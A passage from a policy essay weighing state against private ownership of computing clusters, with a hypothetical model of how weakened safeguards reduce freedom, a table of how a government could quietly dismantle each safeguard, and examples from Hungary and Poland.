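The result is worse if state ownership itself weakens the safeguards. Suppose their strength falls from 0.9 before the purchase to 0.6 afterwards, because the agency that runs the cluster wins exemptions for itself. Freedom then falls from 0.77 to 0.58, whereas the model predicts a gain of 0.05 if the safeguards stay at 0.9.

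The objection also applies to private ownership, and Hungary's newspapers are an example. In the hypothetical case, losing all safeguards leaves people worse off by 0.3 under private ownership and by 0.8 under state ownership.

Some safeguards are also easier to remove quietly than others.

| Safeguard | How a government could end it | Who would probably notice first |
|---|---|---|
| Separate owner and regulator | Dismiss their heads | Staff and the press |
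| Independent allocation | Replace the panel or cut its budget | Applicants |
| Ban on surveillance | Repeal it, or reinterpret it in secret | Legislators if it is repealed, perhaps nobody if it is reinterpreted |
| Encrypted workloads | Order the operator to switch encryption off | Customers whose checks fail |
| Published logs | Stop publishing, or falsify entries | Readers if the logs stop, perhaps only auditors if they are false |
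| Joint ownership | Leave the agreement or seize the site | The other governments |
| Shares without votes | Change the law or the company's rules | Other shareholders |

A visible repeal gives courts, journalists and opponents time to act and users time to move their work. But it does not guarantee that anyone can stop the government. Poland's press reported the takeover of TVP as it happened, yet voters took eight years to remove the party responsible.

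The objection is also less convincing when the threat comes from a single agency or minister. Most officials cannot rewrite the law. If a police chief wants an unlawful search, the operator can refuse to run it or a judge can rule against him. Domestic rules offer little protection against a government that controls parliament and the courts. The remaining safeguards are those the government cannot repeal alone, such as a partner country's control over machines in that country, or those that leave it less to seize, such as a smaller public cluster.
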